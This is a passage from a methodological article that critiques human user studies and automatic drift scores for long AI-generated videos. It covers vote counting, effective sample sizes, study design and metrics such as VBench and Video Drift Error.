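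Second place is also somewhat uncertain because judges named only the best video, as in *Echo-Infinity*. LongLive and MemFlow were effectively compared only when a judge did not prefer OmniMem, which happened in 44% of the votes on consistency. A full ranking would have settled their order with little extra effort, because the judges had already watched all three videos.

### When the overall verdict follows consistency

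Lu and colleagues found no such reversal. Their judges scored every video on three questions, from 1 for poor to 4 for good.

| Model | Consistency over time | Dynamic complexity | Overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Forcing | 3.60 | 3.72 | 3.75 |
| LongLive | 2.79 | 2.38 | 2.75 |
| CausVid | 1.81 | 1.73 | 1.87 |
| Self-Forcing | 1.19 | 1.75 | 1.27 |

Each of the three rivals had an overall score within 0.08 points of its consistency score. Self-Forcing scored slightly higher than CausVid on dynamic complexity but much lower on consistency and overall.

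Perhaps these judges cared more about consistency than the OmniMem judges did, but Lu and colleagues also explicitly included it in overall preference, which they defined as a combination of visual fidelity, coherence, motion and the experience of watching. The two papers' "overall" results are therefore answers to different questions.

The judges may also have let one impression affect all their scores. They gave LongLive a much better score for dynamic complexity than Self-Forcing, even though the automatic dynamic degree in the paper's one-minute test was 35.54 for LongLive and 54.94 for Self-Forcing. The judges weren't necessarily wrong, because the question was about natural and engaging motion, and a lot of movement in a collapsing picture is not natural or engaging. But people who had seen a video fall apart may also have marked it down on every question.

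### What a score can show

In *Reward Forcing*, Self-Forcing averaged 1.19 for consistency on a rating scale where 1, the lowest score, meant "unacceptable quality with major issues". At least 80% of its ratings must have been 1s. A forced choice between videos would have shown only that Self-Forcing came last.

Scores also show how good the winner is, although Lu and colleagues overstate this. They conclude that participants consistently rated their videos as having no noticeable issues, which was the definition of a 4. But the average was 3.60, so some viewers did notice issues. Between about 13% and 40% of the ratings were below 4, depending on whether the lower scores were all 1s, all 3s, or something in between. Publishing how many videos received each score would have shown the exact share.

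The averages also don't match the stated number of ratings. If 20 people each rate 20 videos from a model, they produce 400 whole-number scores, so the average must be a multiple of 1/400, but the published averages are not. All twelve match what 355 ratings per model would give, for a total of 1,420 instead of 1,600. Some participants may have skipped ratings, or the researchers may have excluded some. This hardly affects the result because the model's lead is so large, but the missing 11% could matter in a study with closer scores.

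### Who watches, and for how long

Liu and colleagues describe their judges in the most detail. Of the 93 judges, 42% came from computer science, 28% from AI or machine learning and 18% from the visual arts. Only 15% called themselves beginners. Their average familiarity with video generation was 3.8 out of 5.

Judges like these probably know what drift looks like and may spot it sooner than a general audience would. That helps in finding faults, but is less useful for predicting whether an advertisement's audience would care about them. The judges may also recognise particular models, so hiding the name LongLive does little if a judge has seen many LongLive videos and knows how they repeat.

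The other two papers don't describe their judges' backgrounds. *Reward Forcing* labeled a score of 3 "borderline accept" and a 2 "borderline reject", terms that conference reviewers use to grade papers, which weakly suggests that its judges were researchers. It would be much more useful to know how the researchers recruited their judges and whether any were colleagues.

Each judge in the OmniMem study had a heavy workload of 50 groups of three one-minute videos. Watching them one after another takes two and a half hours, without pauses or replays. At the usual limit of 30 to 45 minutes per session, this would take at least four sessions, but the paper does not report whether the judges took breaks. Playing all three videos in a group at once would cut the total to 50 minutes, but each judge would have to follow three faces at the same time.

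Larger groups make this worse. A judge who watched the four videos in *Reward Forcing* in sequence would finish the first about three minutes before the last. Playing all four together avoids the delay, but makes it easy to miss a slow change in one corner of one video. Comparing minute-long videos in pairs seems worth the extra time.

### How many judgements there really were

Liu and colleagues give two inconsistent descriptions of the size of their study. The main text reports 93 participants and 150 comparisons per pair of models. With five rival models, that makes 750 comparisons in total, or about eight per person. According to the appendix, however, each participant completed 150 comparisons per pair, which would make 69,750 in total.

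The second figure would make more sense if it counted answers instead of viewings, because 50 prompts with three questions each give 150 answers. Even so, each person would have had to watch 250 pairs of videos. At 45 seconds per video, that takes more than three hours if both videos play together and more than six if they play in turn.

The two descriptions lead to different conclusions about DiagDistill's narrowest win, in which it received 54.2% of preferences against MAGI-1, another model that generates video piece by piece. With 150 independent votes, the margin of error would be 8 points and the two models could easily be equal, whereas 13,950 votes would bring the margin under 1 point. The paper reports that all five wins are statistically significant at the 1% level, which would be impossible for the win over MAGI-1 with only 150 votes.

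The percentages don't resolve the matter. No whole number of votes out of 150 gives 54.2%, but the researchers may have dropped some answers. They call the comparisons a forced choice, yet their sample questionnaire lets judges answer "Equal". The preference rates for each pair add up to 100% without any ties.

### Why 400 votes can be worth 83

Even a clear count of votes can make a result look more certain than it is, because votes are not independent when a few people judge the same few videos repeatedly, as in *Echo-Infinity*.

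Someone who dislikes still pictures may vote against LongLive in every group, so their twentieth vote adds little information to their first. Similarly, if a model happens to produce a terrible video for one prompt, all 20 judges will vote against it, but those votes are evidence of only one bad video.

A standard correction estimates how many independent votes would carry the same information. If $n$ is the number of votes, $m$ the number of comparisons each person makes and $k$ the number of people who judge each comparison, then

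$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho_{\text{person}}+(k-1)\rho_{\text{video}}}.$$

Here $\rho_{\text{person}}$ measures how similar two votes by the same person are, and $\rho_{\text{video}}$ measures how similar two votes on the same videos are. Each is 0 if the votes are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.

If 20 people each compare 20 pairs of videos, they cast 400 votes. If those votes were independent, the 95% margin of error on a preference near 50% would be 4.9 points. If $\rho_{\text{person}}$ is 0.1, a modest value chosen for illustration, the 400 votes give as much information as 400/2.9, or about 138, independent votes, and the margin grows to 8.3 points. If $\rho_{\text{video}}$ is also 0.1, the equivalent number falls to 83 and the margin grows to 10.7 points. A model with 57% of the votes would therefore be ahead by more than the margin of error in the first case,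 but not in the other two.

The same correction weakens the reversal in the OmniMem study. If the votes are treated as independent, LongLive leads MemFlow on consistency by 3.3 standard errors and trails it on overall quality by 4.4, where about 2 is the usual threshold for a clear difference. With both correlations at 0.1, the gaps shrink to about 1.2 and 1.6. OmniMem's lead on consistency would still be clear, at about 3.4. The study is a good illustration of why consistency and overall quality need separate questions, but it is weak evidence that LongLive is more consistent than MemFlow.

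Nobody can say whether 0.1 is right for that study, because Zhao, Wu and colleagues report neither confidence intervals nor how often the judges agreed. Lu and colleagues also report neither. Liu and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, which is high on a scale where 0 means judges agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 means they always agree.

High agreement suggests that the judges were seeing the same things, but it also means that after the first few, each additional judge added very little information. If all 93 judged all 50 prompts and $\rho_{\text{video}}$ was roughly 0.78, the 4,650 votes for each question and pair of models would carry about as much information as 64 independent votes, even if each person's votes were otherwise unrelated. The margin of error would be about 12 percentage points.

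| DiagDistill's rival | Share preferring DiagDistill | Clear of a 12-point margin? |
|---|---|---|
| CausVid | 66.1% | yes |
| Wan2.1 | 62.7% | barely |
| Self-Forcing | 59.3% | no |
| SkyReels-V2 | 57.9% | no |
| MAGI-1 | 54.2% | no |

This margin applies to conclusions about prompts in general. For the narrower question of which model made the better videos for these 50 prompts, the judges' agreement makes the result much more certain. Most readers want to know about their own prompts, though, and for them 100 prompts with 15 judges would have been more informative than 50 prompts with 93.

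### Questions without published answers

Liu and colleagues' questionnaire asked judges to rate the first, middle and last 15 seconds of a video separately, as consistent, slightly worse or much worse. This is one of the better ideas in these studies because the answers could have shown roughly when the faults became visible, and whether DiagDistill's advantage over Self-Forcing was there at the start or developed later.

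But the results list only one preference rate for each rival, with no breakdown by question or by stretch of video. The main text still says the study confirmed the model's superiority in visual quality, faithfulness to the prompt and long-term consistency. A single rate of 59.3% can't support all three claims, because DiagDistill might have won easily on visual quality and lost on consistency, as MemFlow did against LongLive.

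The study is also unclear about video length. It covered videos of "up to" 45 seconds, but one of the models compared was Wan2.1, which usually produces five-second clips. The researchers may have extended its clips or shown raters shorter ones, and either would complicate the comparison.

### How the researchers chose the videos

Liu and colleagues used the first 50 prompts from MovieGenBench, Meta's public collection, for their user study. This prevented them from choosing prompts that suited their own model, which any developer could do to win a user study. Anyone can check the prompts against the public list.

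Zhao, Wu and colleagues selected their 50 cases at random, which prevented them from choosing the most flattering videos. However, they drew the cases from a set of prompt sequences they had put together themselves, following the approach used for LongLive. Random selection does not make that set representative, and most people who want a one-minute video probably do not change their instructions every ten seconds.

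The source of the 20 prompts in *Reward Forcing* is unclear. For the sample videos on their website, Lu and colleagues drew on MovieGenBench but focused on moving objects and travel through scenes, which is sensible for displaying a model designed to produce more motion. If the study used similar prompts, they would have favored that model over LongLive, whose weakness is that its videos have too little motion.

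All three studies gave competing models the same prompts and hid which model made each video. *Reward Forcing* assigned random letters to the four videos, and *OmniMem* shuffled the order of the competing videos. Liu and colleagues describe their study as double-blind.

Chance in the generation process gets less attention. A model makes a different video when it starts from different random noise, and only some of these videos may stay coherent. Lu and colleagues allowed for this in their automatic tests of five-second videos by generating five versions for each prompt. In the human studies, judges apparently saw one video per model and prompt. Zhuang and colleagues controlled for some of this variation by giving both models in a pair the same noise. Generating several versions and showing different ones to different judges would control for more of it without adding viewing time.

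### Where whole-video studies disagree

If these studies measured something stable, their results should agree for models that appear in more than one. They agree in placing LongLive above CausVid and Self-Forcing, which it beat by a wide margin in both *Reward Forcing* and the one-minute test by Cai and colleagues.

The studies disagree about whether CausVid or Self-Forcing is better. In *Reward Forcing*, CausVid scored higher on overall preference (1.87 to 1.27). In the study by Cai and colleagues, Self-Forcing scored higher on overall quality (2.69 to 2.06). Liu and colleagues did not compare the two directly, but more of their judges preferred DiagDistill over CausVid than preferred it over Self-Forcing, which also suggests that Self-Forcing was better.

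Random variation in the judges' scores is unlikely to explain gaps this large. The teams used different prompts and perhaps different settings for extending the videos. Self-Forcing was designed for five-second clips, and tests by Yu and colleagues showed that adding an anchor frame greatly reduces its loss of quality over a minute. One team could therefore have run a version that collapses and another a version that doesn't, both under the name Self-Forcing.

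Results for LongLive and MemFlow also differ between studies. In *Echo-Infinity*, they received almost equal shares of the votes at both 30 and 240 seconds, but in the OmniMem study, MemFlow received nearly twice as many votes as LongLive for overall quality. The changing prompts may explain this difference.

Researchers could find out why two teams' results disagree by having both teams show their judges the same video files from CausVid and Self-Forcing. Any remaining disagreement would have to come from the judges, the questions or the way the judges watched. If the disagreement disappeared, the cause would be how the teams had generated the videos.

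## Studies that direct the viewer to the later part of the video

A judge who watches a minute of video can still miss a slow change, or forget it before voting. Some researchers therefore control which parts of a video the judge sees, or which faults the judge has to consider. This makes some late faults easier to catch but usually hides others.

### Compulsory beginnings and endings

The four-minute test in *Echo-Infinity* required judges to watch the first and last ten seconds of every video in full. They could move freely through the 220 seconds in between but had to watch at least 40 seconds of it. They then picked the best of five videos, considering visual quality, consistency, natural motion and fidelity to the prompt together. The written instructions also told them to pay attention to the subject's identity and the background over the long run.

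This rule works well for catching changes that last. For example, in rival models' videos of an astronaut sprinting through an alley in Rio de Janeiro, the outfits and even the number of astronauts change. A judge who watches the opening and then jumps to the ending sees the two versions a moment apart, which makes the difference easier to spot. The rule also means that every judge sees the ending before voting, including any collapse there.

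This approach works less well for faults that come and go. A judge who watches the minimum sees only 18% of the middle. Suppose a video jumps back to its opening once, at second 110, and then continues normally. If judges pick their 40 seconds at random, only five or six of the 30 will see the jump, and the rest will vote as if it had never happened. Real judges probably do better, because dragging the progress bar shows them some frames in passing and they can stop when something looks odd. But the records the researchers analysed contain only the votes, so there is no way to tell from them whether the people who preferred a video had seen its worst moment.

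Assigning each judge a different part of the middle would have helped without adding viewing time. Thirty judges watching 40 seconds each would watch 1,200 seconds in total, enough for at least five people to see every second of every video.

The rule cut the minimum time each judge needed for the 250 four-minute videos from almost 17 hours to just over four. For much longer videos, some kind of sampling is unavoidable. *Echo-Infinity* also generated videos lasting one hour and 24 hours, which its user study did not cover. Sixty seconds is less than 0.1% of a day-long video, so a judge following the same rule would almost certainly miss a brief fault.

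### Four moments from a long story

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LongLive*, chose every moment that the judges saw. Their system generates a story shot by shot, while an AI agent keeps notes on and pictures of the characters, objects and places. The test stories average 34 shots, or about six minutes at 10.5 seconds a shot.

Thirty-two volunteers from the researchers' own community each judged ten stories. For each story they saw the first shot, the last shot, and the shots one third and two thirds of the way through. The competing versions played side by side, with a short note on what happened between the shots.

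The note matters because some changes are intended. In one of the paper's demonstration stories, a man giving a tour of his home stains his shirt, changes into a black T-shirt and shaves. Later prompts don't mention these changes. A judge who knows the story can tell that the man should still be wearing the black T-shirt and that his beard shouldn't reappear.

Judges answered separate questions about identity, location, visual quality and "persistent state", which covers changes that should last, such as the shave. For half the stories, they compared the new memory system with the built-in memory of LongLive-2.0, a later version of LongLive. For the other half, they compared three versions of another model, LongLive-H3.

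| Question | Votes for the new memory, LongLive-2.0 (two versions) | Votes for the new memory, LongLive-H3 (three versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 100% | 96.4% |
| Persistent state | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Location | 93.8% | 94.0% |
| Visual quality | 100% | 43.6% |

The exception is visual quality on LongLive-H3, where 55.1% of the votes went to a version that generates every shot from its prompt alone. Errors can't build up from one shot to the next in that version, so the picture stays clean, but a character may look like a different person in each shot. The 11-point difference could easily be chance, since the 95% interval for the new memory runs from 31 points behind to 9 points ahead, and more than half of the answers were ties.

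Although the new system won near-unanimous votes, it got only 64.5% of the persistent details right when Liu, Yang and colleagues used software to check them across all the stories. The built-in memory got 38.2% right.

This design makes slow change easy to see because a judge can compare a face at the start with the same face two, four and six minutes later, without having to remember it. The shots also play as clips, so a judge could see if a dog had frozen in mid-stride by the last shot.

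However, the judge doesn't see the other 30 shots, and would miss a scene that repeats in shots 15 and 20 or a clumsy transition between unsampled shots. It is also very hard to tell when a problem began. If a face is right in the second sample and wrong in the third, it could have changed at any point in a two-minute stretch.

A fixed sample may also leave out evidence that a judge needs. If the man is out of view in the last shot, nobody can tell whether he is still clean-shaven. Judges could answer "Cannot judge" in such cases instead of guessing or calling a tie. A tie would wrongly suggest that the versions had done equally well. Judges chose "Cannot judge" in only 11 of 1,280 answers, and playback failures may account for some of those. The four shots therefore seem to have usually contained enough evidence, although some judges may have answered without it.

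With all versions of a story playing together, the samples again took much less time to watch, about six minutes per person compared with 53 for the whole stories. Liu, Yang and colleagues note that they used only one generated video per story and version, and that their volunteers were a convenience sample. Neither limitation is likely to reverse a lead of 98 to 2, but either could matter for a close result like the one on visual quality.

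### Questions about particular faults

Judges can also watch a whole video with a particular fault in mind. Annotators for the original *VBench* (2023) received separate written instructions for each of 16 qualities. When they judged whether the main subject stayed consistent, they had to consider only how the subject looked and ignore flicker and the prompt.

The annotators also trained by labelling 60 samples each, and the researchers reviewed every wrong label with them before the main task. Afterwards, annotators rechecked 20% of each batch of 60. The same training would suit long videos, where a judge might otherwise confuse a changed face with falling picture quality. As with expert judges, though, trained annotators' answers are less useful for predicting what bothers ordinary viewers.

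Annotators can also disagree when the questions are narrow. In *NarrLV*, three annotators watched each pair of long videos and answered three questions in a set order, using a breakdown of the prompt as a guide. For some pairs, all three annotators chose different answers.

A question can direct viewers to a particular time in a video as well as to a particular fault. *LongAV-Compass* (Liu, Shi et al., 2026) divides each script for a one-minute video into timed events, with questions about each one. In a skincare advertisement, one woman recommends a serum to another in the first 18 seconds, and the second woman tries it between seconds 35 and 50. One question about the opening event is whether two women and a skincare product are visible. Software answers these questions in the benchmark, but people could too, and a question about the closing shot of the bottle would require them to watch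 the last ten seconds.

Such questions would still miss identity drift. If Xiao Ya has a different face at second 35, two women are still visible, so the answer is still yes. A judge would need a question that compares the two moments, such as "Is the woman trying the serum the same one who sat by the window at the start?"

Liu, Shi and colleagues asked broader questions in their own pilot study, where people rated 40 cases for content fidelity, visual quality and long-video stability. The researchers matched the stability ratings with automatic scores for story structure and smooth transitions. A low stability rating could therefore mean that the face changed, that events happened in the wrong order, or that the picture jumped between events.

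Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoCoT2V-Bench*, tested 17 methods on 234 detailed prompts. Three experienced annotators scored a random 5% of the videos, or about 200 if each method made one video per prompt. They scored several qualities separately, including character and background consistency, so their scores were better suited to finding identity drift.

Liu, Shi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.867 between their automatic scores and human scores for long-video stability in their pilot, while Zheng and colleagues report only 0.47 for character consistency.

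Much of the gap may come from the method of comparison. Liu, Shi and colleagues first turned the ratings into an average win rate for each model, so they calculated their correlation from at most 11 points. The models also range from leading commercial systems to much weaker open ones, and such large differences in quality are easy to see. Even with all 11 models, a correlation of 0.867 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.56 to 0.96. Zheng and colleagues appear to have compared scores for individual videos, which is a much harder test.

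The three annotators in *LoCoT2V-Bench* also rated 100 other videos, and those ratings determined the weight of each component in the automatic score for movement. The score's correlation of 0.54 with their later ratings therefore partly reflects how well the weights match these three people's preferences.

*DirectorBench* (2026) evaluates long videos with detailed checkpoints for script, picture, sound and stability. It too reports that its scores align with human judgement, but a correlation between software and people does not show how often the judges agreed with one another, which anyone designing a human study also needs to know.

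### Rating while watching

A rating given at the end of a video doesn't show when a fault appeared. The questionnaire in the DiagDistill study came closest to showing this, with separate questions about the first, middle and last 15 seconds.

Television engineers have a more precise method, one of the procedures in ITU-R BT.500, in which viewers move a slider as they watch to give a score for every moment. If a video jumps at second 33 and then recovers, the score should drop shortly afterwards and climb back. This can also avoid the recency effect, because viewers don't have to remember the jump until the end.

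The slider shows roughly when something went wrong, but not what. A drop from 80 to 50 might mean a changed face, a blurry picture or a boring stretch. People also react at different speeds, so averaging their scores can make a sudden fault look gradual. A viewer who doesn't notice a slow change has no reason to move the slider.

For generated video, it may be simpler to have judges press a key when they see a fault and choose its type from a list. They could then rewind to mark when the fault first became visible, which is often before they noticed it. The user studies in *Echo-Infinity* and *Agentic LongLive* and the whole-video studies in *Reward Forcing* and *OmniMem* used neither a slider nor time-stamped marks.

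### A worked design for two models

Combining these methods could cover most of the gaps. The following design is hypothetical, and its results are invented for illustration.

Models A and B both generate a one-minute video for each of 60 prompts drawn at random from a public collection. Every prompt describes one continuous shot with a person or animal in view at the beginning and end. The researchers add 30 real shots of similar scenes, saved at the same resolution, frame rate and compression.

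Five judges complete each item in the three tasks below, and no judge sees the same video in more than one task.

| Task | What the judge sees | Total viewing time | What it should detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-video choice | Both models' videos for one prompt, in full | 10.0 hours | Faults that affect which video people prefer | Changes that viewers don't notice |
| First against last | The first and last five seconds of one video | 2.1 hours | Lasting changes in a face, colour or layout | Looping, and faults that recover |
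| Marked onset | One video in full, with a key to press at any fault | 12.5 hours | Jumps, visible looping and stalled motion, with their times | Very slow changes |

The real videos appear only in the last two tasks. Viewing takes 24.6 hours, not counting replays. If each of the 1,800 answers takes another 15 seconds, the total is about 32 hours, or 64 minutes each for 30 judges, which fits into two sessions.

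The whole-video choice produces 300 votes, ten from each judge. If votes by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, and so do votes on the same pair, the 300 votes give about as much information as 130 independent ones, and the margin of error is 8.6 points. A 62% preference for A would then be distinguishable from an even split, but a 55% preference would not.

In the first-against-last task, judges read the prompt and then answer whether the person is the same and whether the place is the same, with "Cannot judge" as a third option. For example, they might report a different person in 60% of A's videos and 45% of B's.

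Some of those reports will be mistakes, because a real face can also look different after the person turns or walks into the shade. People can be suspicious of real footage in general. In a blind study in *VGenST-Bench* (2026), non-expert viewers mistook genuine videos for AI output at what the paper calls "a notable rate". If judges in this design report a different person in 15% of the real videos, and make the same mistake equally often with generated ones, the corrected figure for A is

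$$\frac{0.60-0.15}{1-0.15}\approx 53\%.$$

For B it is about 35%. Without the real videos, the researchers would overestimate how often both models changed the person.

Researchers can't tell from real videos how many faults the judges missed. To measure that, they would need videos with faults of a known type and time, like those in *SNF-Bench*. They could also use these videos to measure how long judges usually take to press the key. Adding 30 of them to the last two tasks would take another 2.9 hours of viewing.

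In the onset task, a video counts as faulty once at least three of the five judges have marked the same type of fault. The video's onset time is the median of the times those judges marked. The researchers can then calculate what share of each model's videos is still free of visible faults at any second. Suppose the share is 97% for both model A and model B at second 5, but 70% for A and 35% for B at second 60, mostly because B's motion stalls. A five-second test would have shown no difference between them.

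With these results, A would win the whole-video choice even though it changes people's faces more often. This may be because A's faces change too slowly for viewers to notice, while B's stalled motion is obvious. If so, few judges in the onset task should have marked A's faces. If many did, viewers may have noticed the changes but minded them less than B's stalled motion.

The onset task can't fully settle this, because people looking for faults notice more than people choosing a favourite. After each whole-video judge has voted on their last pair, the researchers could ask whether the person's face changed in either video. Asking earlier would teach the judge what to look for.

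## Automatic drift scores and how they compare with human judgement

The two-model test designed above would take about 32 hours of people's time. To evaluate LongTake, Park and colleagues compared ten models on 128 prompts at 30 seconds and 251 prompts at 60 seconds. With one video per prompt, that is about 52 hours of footage, and software scored all of it.

Most claims about long video are based on automatic drift scores. Some scores compare frames with each other, and others compare the end of a video with its beginning. More recently, researchers have also used vision-language models, which process both images and text, to evaluate videos.

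### Comparing frames with each other

VBench's score for subject consistency uses DINO, a network that turns a frame into a list of numbers describing its content. Frames with similar content get similar lists. If $d_t$ is the list for frame $t$, scaled to length 1, a video of $n$ frames scores

$$S=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n}\frac{\langle d_1,d_t\rangle+\langle d_{t-1},d_t\rangle}{2}.$$

The first product compares each frame with the opening frame, and the second compares it with the previous frame. A frozen video gets a perfect score of 1. A slow change barely affects the second product, because neighbouring frames look almost identical even while one face is turning into another.

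VBench-Long cuts a long video into short pieces and scores each piece. This makes slow change harder to detect if the software compares each frame with the first frame of its own piece. Suppose a woman's face changes steadily over a minute, so that its similarity to the first frame falls from 1 to 0.7. The whole video scores about 0.925. If the video is cut into 30 two-second pieces and the similarity falls by 0.01 within each, every piece scores about 0.9975, and so does their average. The software can recover the lost information only if it also compares the pieces with one another.

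Stillness strongly affects these scores in practice. *TempoMaster* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that first generates the whole video at a low frame rate, then fills in the missing frames. The paper scores it and four other models on videos of 121 and 500 frames, or about 5 and 21 seconds at 24 frames a second.

| Model | Subject consistency, 121 frames | Subject consistency, 500 frames | Dynamic degree, 121 frames | Dynamic degree, 500 frames |
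|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGI-1 | 97.66 | 98.26 | 32.24 | 21.38 |
| FramePack | 98.24 | 98.68 | 22.87 | 16.82 |
| MMPL | 95.67 | 96.25 | 69.25 | 49.26 |
| SkyReels-V2 | 96.40 | 96.04 | 49.93 | 53.28 |
| TempoMaster | 98.24 | 97.41 | 37.37 | 41.10 |

Three of the five models scored as more consistent when their videos were four times as long, although drift should lower consistency. Their longer videos also contained less motion. The other two models' longer videos contained more motion and scored as less consistent.

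The results from Park and colleagues fit the same pattern. Across their ten models, the rank correlation between subject consistency and dynamic degree is −0.85 at 30 seconds and −0.72 at 60 seconds. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since a subject who turns around does look different. But the score cannot distinguish that change from the subject's face turning into a different one, so a developer can raise the score by reducing motion.

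### What viewers thought of the same models

Ma and colleagues warn that VBench's scores for subject consistency, background consistency and smoothness favour videos with little motion. They therefore treated human ratings as their main evidence. Twenty people rated 500-frame videos from 1 to 5 on several qualities. The instructions for content consistency covered changes in the subject's appearance, repetitive or incoherent motion, colour shifts and blur, and assigned a score of 1 to significant drift.

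Four of the models have both automatic drift scores and human scores. Zhang and Agrawala introduced FramePack in their paper on packing frame context.

| Model | Subject consistency, VBench | Content consistency, people | Motion smoothness, VBench | Dynamic degree, VBench | Motion quality, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FramePack | 98.68 | 3.67 | 99.54 | 16.82 | 2.88 |
| TempoMaster | 97.41 | 3.68 | 98.94 | 41.10 | 3.45 |
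| MMPL | 96.25 | 2.44 | 98.82 | 49.26 | 2.65 |
| SkyReels-V2 | 96.04 | 2.64 | 99.07 | 53.28 | 3.02 |

On consistency, human ratings and VBench scores agree about which two models are better, but the size of a VBench gap predicts much less reliably how far apart people rate the models. FramePack leads TempoMaster by 1.3 points on VBench, and people rated the two the same. TempoMaster leads SkyReels-V2 by 1.4 points, and people rated it more than a point higher on a five-point scale.

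Ma and colleagues point out that FramePack's motion did much worse in human ratings than on VBench. This is true of VBench's smoothness score, where FramePack ranked first, but its dynamic degree was by far the lowest of the four, so one VBench metric did indicate a problem with its motion. Dynamic degree can't replace human ratings of motion either, since MMPL had the second-highest dynamic degree and the lowest human rating.

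Despite the warning, VBench's total score ranked the four models in the same order as people's average ratings did, with TempoMaster first, then FramePack, SkyReels-V2 and MMPL. With only four models, a random ranking would match that order one time in 24.

The human judgements and automatic scores are for different videos, which weakens all of these comparisons. The VBench scores are for videos made from VBench's own image-to-video prompts, while people judged videos made from 150 image-and-text pairs that the researchers collected from users and artists. This difference in prompts may explain some of the disagreement over motion.

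### Whether the motion lasts

Dynamic degree relies on optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture moves between frames. Minar and colleagues found that a sliding background can count as motion. They add that the score measures total motion, not whether it continues. A river that rushes for twenty seconds and then stands still could score as well as one that flows gently for a minute. The background score does not correct for this, because suppressing motion does not lower it. VBench also has no direct penalty for what Minar and colleagues call texture hardening, where moving water turns into a fixed, over-sharpened pattern.

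One proposal is to measure drift and stagnation in different parts of the picture. Drift is how far the regions that should stay still have moved since the first frame. Stagnation is the fall over time in average optical flow within the regions that should move. If the optical flow in a river averages four pixels a frame in the first ten seconds and one pixel in the last ten, the river has lost three quarters of its motion, whether or not the banks have moved. If the camera moves, software would first have to work out how much of the flow the camera caused.

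A high dynamic degree can also raise a drifting model's overall ranking. In the 60-second test by Park and colleagues, Rolling Forcing had a dynamic degree of 95.69 and came fourth of ten on overall VBench quality, ahead of Self Gradient Forcing, whose dynamic degree was 53.06. Yet Self Gradient Forcing scored better on subject consistency and aesthetic quality, and its picture quality changed less than half as much from beginning to end. In one example, Rolling Forcing's video drifts into close-ups of its subject. A viewer who asked for a running dog might not count that kind of motion in the model's favour.

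### Comparing the end with the beginning

Endpoint measures address the slow change that frame comparisons can miss. Let $H$ be the average imaging quality of the first five seconds (the head) and $T$ the average for the last five (the tail). The drift score is

$$|T-H|,$$

and lower is better. Imaging quality comes from a network that learned from people's ratings of smartphone photographs. It looks for problems such as blur, noise and bad exposure in one frame at a time, so it has no means of telling whether the face in the last frame belongs to the same woman.

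Park and colleagues advise reading endpoint change alongside imaging quality itself, because a stable score can still be low. A video that is equally blurry throughout has an endpoint change of zero, as does one that degrades in the middle and then recovers.

*Inferix* (2025), which presents software for running long-video models, uses a measure called Video Drift Error that takes in the middle as well. It divides the video into $N$ equal segments, scores each one, and adds up the relative changes from the first segment. In general form,

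$$\mathrm{VDE}=\sum_{i=2}^{N}w_i\,\frac{|q_i-q_1|}{q_1},$$

where $q_i$ is the quality of segment $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Any quality score can go into the formula, so the same calculation can track sharpness, motion or the subject's appearance.

The following videos are invented. Each lasts 20 seconds and has four segments, and the three later segments carry equal weight.

| Video | Quality of the four segments | \|T−H\| | Video Drift Error |
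|---|---|---|---|
| Good throughout | 70, 70, 70, 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor throughout | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails in the middle | 70, 40, 40, 70 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Gets worse | 70, 65, 60, 55 | 15 | 0.14 |
| Gets better | 55, 60, 65, 70 | 15 | 0.18 |

Video Drift Error detects the failure in the middle, but it still does not distinguish a good video from a uniformly poor one. Neither measure reflects the direction of change, either. The video that improves gets the same endpoint score as the one that declines, but its Video Drift Error is worse because the formula divides by the starting quality, which is lower. Publishing the segment scores would avoid all these problems and let readers see roughly when the quality fell.

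Endpoint figures from different papers don't always agree. Yu and colleagues measured a similar gap between the first and last segments in the anchor-frame tests described earlier.

| Model, one-minute videos | Yu and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Causal-Forcing | 12.96 | 12.97 |
| Self-Forcing | 12.73 | 6.65 |

The figures for Causal-Forcing are almost identical, but those for Self-Forcing differ by nearly a factor of two. As a result, one team's figures show the two models drifting equally, while the other's show Causal-Forcing drifting about twice as much as Self-Forcing. Differences in the prompts, the segment length or the settings for extending the videos could explain this. Comparing Park and colleagues' 30-second and 60-second results also requires care, because they used different prompts for each length.

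### Asking a vision-language model

Picture-quality scores can be wrong for the frames that drift produces. The paper that introduced Self-Forcing++ reports that VBench can give over-exposed and degraded frames higher scores than normal ones. If so, an endpoint measure built on those scores could record a video's drift into over-exposure as an improvement. The paper proposes using a vision-language model to rate the video's stability instead.

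Park and colleagues used a related score, in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rates how stable the exposure is throughout the video. These are some of their results for 60-second videos. Higher exposure stability scores are better.

| Model | Endpoint change in imaging quality | Exposure stability |
|---|---|---|
| Causal-Forcing | 12.97 | 2.07 |
| Rolling Forcing | 6.69 | 3.80 |
| Self-Forcing | 6.65 | 2.69 |
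| MemRoPE | 3.69 | 3.91 |
| LongLive | 2.69 | 3.83 |

Self-Forcing and Rolling Forcing have nearly the same endpoint change, but Gemini rated Self-Forcing's exposure as far less stable. The two models probably fail in different ways, which the endpoint score alone would not show.

MemRoPE, a method that condenses old frames into a few memory entries, had the best exposure score of all ten models, but in one of the paper's 60-second examples it duplicates the dog. An exposure score measures lighting, so it doesn't penalise an extra animal if the lighting is right. A developer who wants a vision-language model to check for changed faces or extra animals has to ask it about them specifically, then check whether its answers are accurate.

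### Testing the judges on long videos

Matsuda and colleagues built SLVMEval to test how well automatic judges evaluate long videos. They started from real videos, already divided into captioned clips, and made a damaged copy of each. Most kinds of damage affected only five clips. The videos average 19 minutes, and the longest runs almost three hours. A judge sees both versions of a video, with the joined captions as the prompt, and must say which version is better on a named quality.

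The study tested eight automatic judges. Six of them came from using GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and the open vision-language model Qwen3-VL in two ways each. The models either judged the frames directly or first described each video in words and then compared the descriptions with the prompt. The other two judges were CLIPScore, which measures how well pictures match a text, and VideoScore, a model trained on human ratings of short videos. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

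| Quality | Damage to the chosen clips | People | Best automatic judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics | contrast reduced | 96.5% | 90.1% (GPT-5) |
| Technical quality | resolution halved | 91.8% | 85.8% (GPT-5) |
| Appearance style | turned into a painting, cartoon or similar | 95.2% | 88.9% (GPT-5) |
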